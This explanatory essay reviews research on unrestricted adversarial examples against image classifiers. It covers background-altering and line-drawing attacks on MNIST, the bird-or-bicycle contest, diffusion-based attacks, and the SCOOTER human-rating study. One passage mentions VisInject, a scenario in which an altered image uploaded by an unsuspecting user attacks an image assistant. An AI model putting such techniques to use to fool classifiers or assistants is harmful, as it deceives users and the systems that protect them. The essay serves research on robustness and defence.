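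In the disguise example, cameras compare every face with a list of banned people, while guards look for covered faces and odd behaviour but don't know who is on the list. The group can use any disguise that passes for an ordinary, mostly uncovered face. Sending a stranger through the gate would fool nobody and wouldn't help the group, which wants to get one of its own members inside. The correct answer in this case depends on who is under the disguise, which the picture may not reveal, so a labelling oracle that only looks at the picture could be as wrong as the camera system.

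A human listener can also prevent an attacker from simply replacing the input. Suppose an attacker wants a smart speaker to unlock a door. A clearly spoken command would work even on a perfect speech recogniser, so it wouldn't expose a fault, but someone in the room would hear it. The attacker therefore needs audio that sounds like a harmless voicemail or advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues admit that this example needs further assumptions, because a speaker that confirms commands aloud would reveal the attack.

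Spammers can write any text that delivers the advertisement, without starting from a given message, and some draw image advertisements from scratch to get past filters. Malware authors have similar freedom as long as the program still does its damage. For pictures, a content-preserving change to a photo of a cat must still show the same cat, whereas a content constraint might accept a picture of any cat. Under a content constraint, an attacker can find one misclassified cat picture and submit it every time, as in the test set attack.

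Some of these sets contain others. An indistinguishable change also preserves the content, and an attacker who may submit any picture of a cat may submit an altered photograph of this one. A classifier that withstands every input in a larger set therefore withstands every input in the sets it contains. Practical obstacles, such as having to build a mask, can further restrict the attacker in any of the five cases.

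Gilmer and colleagues recommend starting from attacks that people already carry out. They praise work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers were deliberately misspelling words that filters look for, and built a filter to handle the misspellings. The filter still made errors in the worst case, but it addressed an attack that spammers were using.

### Changing the background of a digit

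Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3. Instead of that limit, they required only that the picture still clearly show the original digit.

Their first attack changes only the background. It treats a pixel as foreground if it is within two steps, counted horizontally and vertically, of any pixel brighter than 0.7. A single bright pixel therefore makes itself and 12 neighbours foreground, so every stroke has a margin that the attacker can't change. The attacker may set all other pixels to any value. This attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

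These perturbations are large in every Lp norm. A limit loose enough to allow them would also allow pictures of other digits, so no classifier could be both correct and robust within it. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that improving the usual defences is unlikely to stop the attack.

The other attack draws a line across the digit at a random angle. The attacker needs no gradient and knows nothing about the network or its training data. They try lines until the network's classification changes, which took a median of six tries.

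Both attacks are assumed to preserve the digit because of how they are designed, and human labellers didn't vote on the results. The margin makes that assumption fairly safe for the background attack. It is riskier for a random line, because a stroke across a 1 can make it look like a different symbol, and some of the network's changed answers may have been reasonable. The experiment also doesn't show that training against L∞ perturbations caused the failure. The network could also have failed because it was trained only on digits on a black background, and so was never trained to ignore what surrounds them.

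Gilmer and colleagues suggest a test based on the same idea, in which people would judge each family of changes once instead of judging every picture. Researchers would collect several families that people accept as harmless, such as lines or new backgrounds, and leave some of them out of training. Accuracy on the families left out would estimate how well the classifier copes with harmless changes it wasn't trained on. The test probably makes the classifier look more robust than it is, because random changes fool networks less often than changes an attacker designs for them.

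### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image and people would judge what it showed. The classifier has to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers get its source code and the trained network. An attacker wins if the classifier answers "bird" for an image that all the human judges agree obviously shows a bicycle, or the other way round, so ambiguous images don't count.

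Replacing a bird with a bicycle doesn't help the attacker under these rules, because the judges label the picture that the attacker submits. A single confident mistake breaks a defence, so normally only a perfect classifier would succeed. But Brown and colleagues let the classifier abstain on anything an attacker sends, as long as it correctly classifies at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. A classifier can therefore succeed without recognising every strange bicycle, provided it never labels one as a bird.

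The organisers chose this task because people can reliably label almost any picture for it and existing networks could reach perfect accuracy on ordinary test pictures. It was still too hard to solve without machine learning. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize pool. Each team of attackers could submit up to ten images a day. The organisers would publish the images and send them to the judges every week, and defenders could appeal against a verdict.

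The main contest was to follow a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two of them, including the Boundary Attack, alter pixels without access to the network's internals, and the third rotates and shifts the picture. Brown and colleagues expected the warm-up to attract "uninteresting" defences that would beat these attacks and little else, but they wanted proof that the task was solvable before offering the large prize.

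The contest seems never to have got past its warm-up stage. The organisers promised in Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* to keep an up-to-date leaderboard of the best defences. Goodfellow (2019) still wrote of an eventual winner in *A Research Agenda*. In May 2024 the project page, Google Brain's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, still described the warm-up as under way. It lists one of the organisers' own networks, dated October 2018, with accuracies ranging from 98.8% on one test to 2.5% on another.

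### Attacks that use image generators

Attackers can also use an image generator to make pictures that probably show the intended subject. In 2018 Song and co-authors created adversarial images from scratch with a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce new pictures resembling those in a data set. These images have no starting image, so there is no perturbation to measure, and proofs of a network's robustness don't cover them. Goodfellow reported in a lecture that year that the images looked unperturbed to a human observer yet fooled even networks with such proofs.

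Most later attacks of this kind start from a photograph. Some recolour regions that could plausibly have many colours, such as a wall, and leave faces and skies alone. Others change the texture of an object or the colour of someone's hair. Newer attacks use diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in steps. The attacker converts the photograph into a shorter list of numbers that the model uses to represent it, changes some of those numbers, and has the model redraw the picture. Small changes to the list tend to alter the scene rather than add specks to it. Some of these attacks put an Lp limit on the change to the list, so they still use a distance, but they measure it between lists instead of between pixels.

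Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, connect generator-based attacks to the search for the smallest perturbation. With D for the distance and g for the penalty on the classifier's answer, that search minimises D(x, x*) + c·g(x*). The same picture minimises this sum and has the highest probability under a distribution proportional to

e^(−c·g(x*)) × e^(−D(x, x*)).

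The left factor is larger for pictures that fool the classifier, and the right factor is larger for pictures close to x. If D is the squared L2 length, the right factor is a bell curve around x. But the attacker can replace the right factor with any distribution that gives high probability to pictures with the intended content, including one that an image generator has learned.

Zhang and colleagues use this freedom to attack with a subject, such as a particular corgi, instead of a single photograph. They adapt the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to a few photographs of the dog, use the language model GPT-4o to describe varied scenes, and generate pictures of the dog in those scenes. They then train a second generator on the enlarged collection to supply the right-hand factor. The attack produces new pictures of the corgi that the classifier labels as something else. These pictures must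 show the corgi, but they don't have to be content-preserving changes to an existing photograph. Zhang and colleagues report a higher success rate than for attacks on a single photograph.

They also describe a familiar problem with the single-photograph version. A robust classifier has learned its classes well enough that pushing a picture towards "goldfish" tends to make it look like a goldfish. The altered picture therefore rarely fools the classifier while keeping the meaning of the original.

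Spreading the right-hand factor over more pictures makes this easier to avoid, and a short calculation shows why. Let q be a distribution proportional to e^(−β·D(μ, x*)), centred on a point μ, and let p be the distribution of pictures that produce the attacker's chosen answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, a standard measure of their mismatch, changes with β at the rate

E_p[D] − E_q[D],

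which is the average distance from μ under p minus the average under q. Pictures with the attacker's chosen answer lie further from μ on average, so the rate is positive. Lowering β spreads q out and reduces the mismatch.

The calculation doesn't guarantee that a picture from the wider distribution still shows the corgi. Lowering β, like raising ε, lets the attacker go further from the centre and weakens the assurance about content. Zhang and colleagues seem to have met this problem in practice. Among equally successful pictures, one of their selection rules picks the one with the lowest classifier confidence, to filter out those that have drifted away from the dog.

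### Asking people whether the pictures look real

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) found that many papers on unrestricted attacks either didn't assess how natural the images looked or relied on automatic scores. Several asked people to judge the images, but without a sound statistical basis. *SCOOTER* provides a procedure for running these human studies online and formally defines what the attacks are supposed to produce.

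The definition starts with an image x that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. A transformation with no Lp limit on the pixels turns x into x′. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

- people's most common label for x′ is the same as for x;
- the classifier gives x′ a different label;
- the average human rating of how modified the images look differs by at most Δ between altered and original images.

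Requiring a single correct label excludes ambiguous ImageNet photographs that have several acceptable labels. The condition on ratings compares averages, so it describes an attack as a whole better than it describes one image. It is also much stricter than a requirement to preserve content. A lizard with red blotches is still a lizard, and people can still watch a boxing match with a border around it, but both could fail the condition on ratings.

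Fazlija and colleagues tested six published attacks on a ResNet-50, a common image network, whose training had included L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. They chose it because it was the most robust ResNet-50 on RobustBench. They ran the attacks on 2,966 ImageNet photographs, and 346 people then rated real and altered pictures on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Participants first passed a colour-vision test and a check that they understood the task. Each then rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures selected at random, so a participant might never see the original of an altered picture.

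An ordinary significance test checks for a difference, and failing to find one doesn't show that two sets of pictures look alike. SCOOTER therefore uses an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if there is evidence that the two sets' average ratings are within 0.2 of each other. The 0.2 margin comes from how much ratings of real photographs varied in simulations based on the first three studies.

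| Attack | Method | Photographs on which it fooled the network | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

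None of the attacks passed. Failing an equivalence test doesn't by itself prove a difference, but even for AdvPP the gap between the ratings is 1.1, more than five times the tolerance. None of these attacks produces unrestricted adversarial examples under the definition that Fazlija and colleagues propose, with Δ = 0.2. The study is a demanding test because its participants knew they were looking for modified pictures. Someone scrolling past the same pictures might suspect nothing. Participants also rated only how modified the pictures looked, not what they showed, so the ratings don't show how often the attacks preserved the content.

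Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the network doesn't correlate with how real its pictures look. However, their figures suggest that more successful attacks produce less realistic pictures, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over the six attacks. Natural Color Fool succeeded most often and its pictures looked the least real, while AdvPP succeeded least often and its pictures looked the most real. Six attacks are too few to establish a rule, but a conflict between fooling the network and escaping notice would fit what Zhang and colleagues describe for single photographs.

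### The cost of human judgement

One SCOOTER study costs about £215 and evaluates one attack on one network. For Natural Color Fool, about 2,700 altered pictures received 3,050 ratings, little more than one each. Those ratings are enough to judge the attack on average but far too few to determine whether a particular picture passes.

Using human judges is harder during the search for an adversarial image than in the final check, because a person would have to look at every version of the picture that a method such as PGD tries. Researchers therefore use a substitute for human judgment during the search, such as a generator, and may ask people to check the results afterwards.

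Automatic judges are cheap but have not been good enough. Fazlija and colleagues had GPT-4o rate a complete set of 2,966 pictures for less than $5. It gave negative ratings to only 29% of the AdvPP pictures, and its average rating for them was on the "real" side of the scale, whereas the human average was on the "modified" side. A newer model might do better, but someone would first have to check its ratings against human ones. A combination of standard image-quality scores did worse than GPT-4o. It put Natural Color Fool first, and its ranking was almost the reverse of the human one. Gilmer and colleagues had pointed out that automatic judging can be circular, since some of the best measures of similar content are themselves neural networks.

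Human verdicts are also open to dispute. Brown and colleagues' contest requires unanimity, while Tramèr and colleagues accepted 70% agreement. Both rules are defensible, but they would give different results for the same pictures. Judgements also depend on what else people see. Unaltered photographs scored about 0.9 to 1.0 in four of the SCOOTER studies but only 0.59 alongside the AdvPP pictures, because participants became less sure of everything. Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 people to the first study, but only 74 gave usable ratings. Many failed the colour-vision test after reporting normal vision, some probably because they weren't paying attention.

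### Whether real attackers need to be subtle

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service that someone could attack only by making an undetectable change, and couldn't find a compelling example, although papers on defences often present small perturbations as a security threat. A subtle change can help an attacker, because it makes the attack easier to deny and slower to discover. But an attacker who can't make a subtle change can usually make a visible one or start from a different picture.

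The most common example in this literature is a stop sign that a self-driving car misreads after a slight alteration. Making such an alteration takes expertise, and it may not work on the car's actual network or in different light. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it is easier and works every time. In a well-known experiment on real signs, the alterations were easy to see. Cars must also cope with signs that the wind has blown down, junctions where a sign is missing, and pedestrians wearing T-shirts with road signs on them. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that making a classifier resist tiny perturbations is an improvement if it then misreads ordinary stop signs more often.

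Other examples have a similar weakness, because a person may check the image and a subtle perturbation is designed not to change what a person sees. If a speed camera misreads a subtly altered number plate, a person may review the photograph and read the plate correctly, so the driver does better with a spray or simulated mud that hides the number from everyone. If a cash machine reads too large a sum on an altered cheque, a bank clerk who looks at the cheque will reverse the payment, so the attacker does better with a forgery that also fools the clerk.

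Some attackers have a fixed starting image. Goodfellow considers a guard who photographs every visitor to a building, and an intruder who wears patterned glasses so that the face recognition system identifies them as someone with access. The intruder has to start from their own face, and every failed attempt risks arrest. The share of people whom such glasses could get inside is therefore a useful measure, and it resembles an error rate under a limited perturbation. This measure matters less if a group of attackers can buy the same system and test it at home, because they need only one member for whom the glasses work.

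Image assistants, which barely existed in 2018, offer another case. In the *VisInject* scenario, the altered picture must not alarm the innocent user who uploads it. If that user has never seen the original, the picture only has to look unsuspicious, so a visible texture or an odd tint might be acceptable.

### Whether robustness carries over to other attacks

Goodfellow agrees that real attackers won't stay within a norm limit. He calls the Lp problem the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is easy to work with. In a footnote to a paper he wrote with Gilmer and others, he adds that research on small perturbations can expose shortcomings of deep networks and may help security later. Carlini and colleagues give another reason for such research, one that doesn't depend on attackers. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random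 tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but a deliberate search for the worst case might find it.

These are good reasons to study the problem, but they don't show that solving it would protect against other attacks. Carlini and colleagues accept that it might not. They claim only that a classifier that fails under small Lp limits will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic threat models too, and they don't test this claim.

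For some attackers the claim follows because the changes they may make include the tiny ones. The boxing pirate may make any change that preserves the match, so if tiny changes fool the copyright system, the pirate can use them. But the pirate has to find them first, and may not have the access to the system that the strongest attacks need. A thief who holds a mask up to a phone can't set individual pixels, so a classifier could fail an L∞ test badly and still withstand the thief.

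The claim is hard to refute in practice because almost every image classifier makes mistakes on ordinary pictures, and so fails against an attacker who may choose freely among them. The claim would therefore be true even if the two kinds of robustness were unrelated. For choosing a defence, it matters more whether, and by how much, extra Lp robustness increases resistance to other attacks.

Adversarial training seems to help against attacks that resemble the ones used in training, since Wang's L∞-trained networks also became more robust to L1 and L2 attacks. But this isn't reliable. Goodfellow notes that an L1 attack could break the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. L∞ training gave only limited protection against the rotations and pixel movements that Jordan and colleagues tried, and the MNIST network had no resistance to new backgrounds.

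In 2025 tests by Fazlija and colleagues, an L∞-trained ResNet-50 withstood AdvPP on 92% of the photographs but Natural Color Fool on only 8%. L∞ training clearly doesn't prevent attacks that recolour a whole scene. It may explain the resistance to AdvPP, but the attackers built their images against only this defended network. Measuring the benefit of L∞ training would require running the same attacks directly on an ordinary ResNet-50.

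Fazlija and colleagues mention that L∞ training may force colour attacks to make more obvious changes, a benefit that success rates would not measure. The altered pictures in their study looked cruder than the samples in the papers that introduced the attacks, though those papers may have shown only their best pictures. If the training did cause the difference, it would help wherever an attack has to get past a watchful person, such as the guards in the disguise example. It would not help against the boxing pirate, whose viewers put up with obvious changes.
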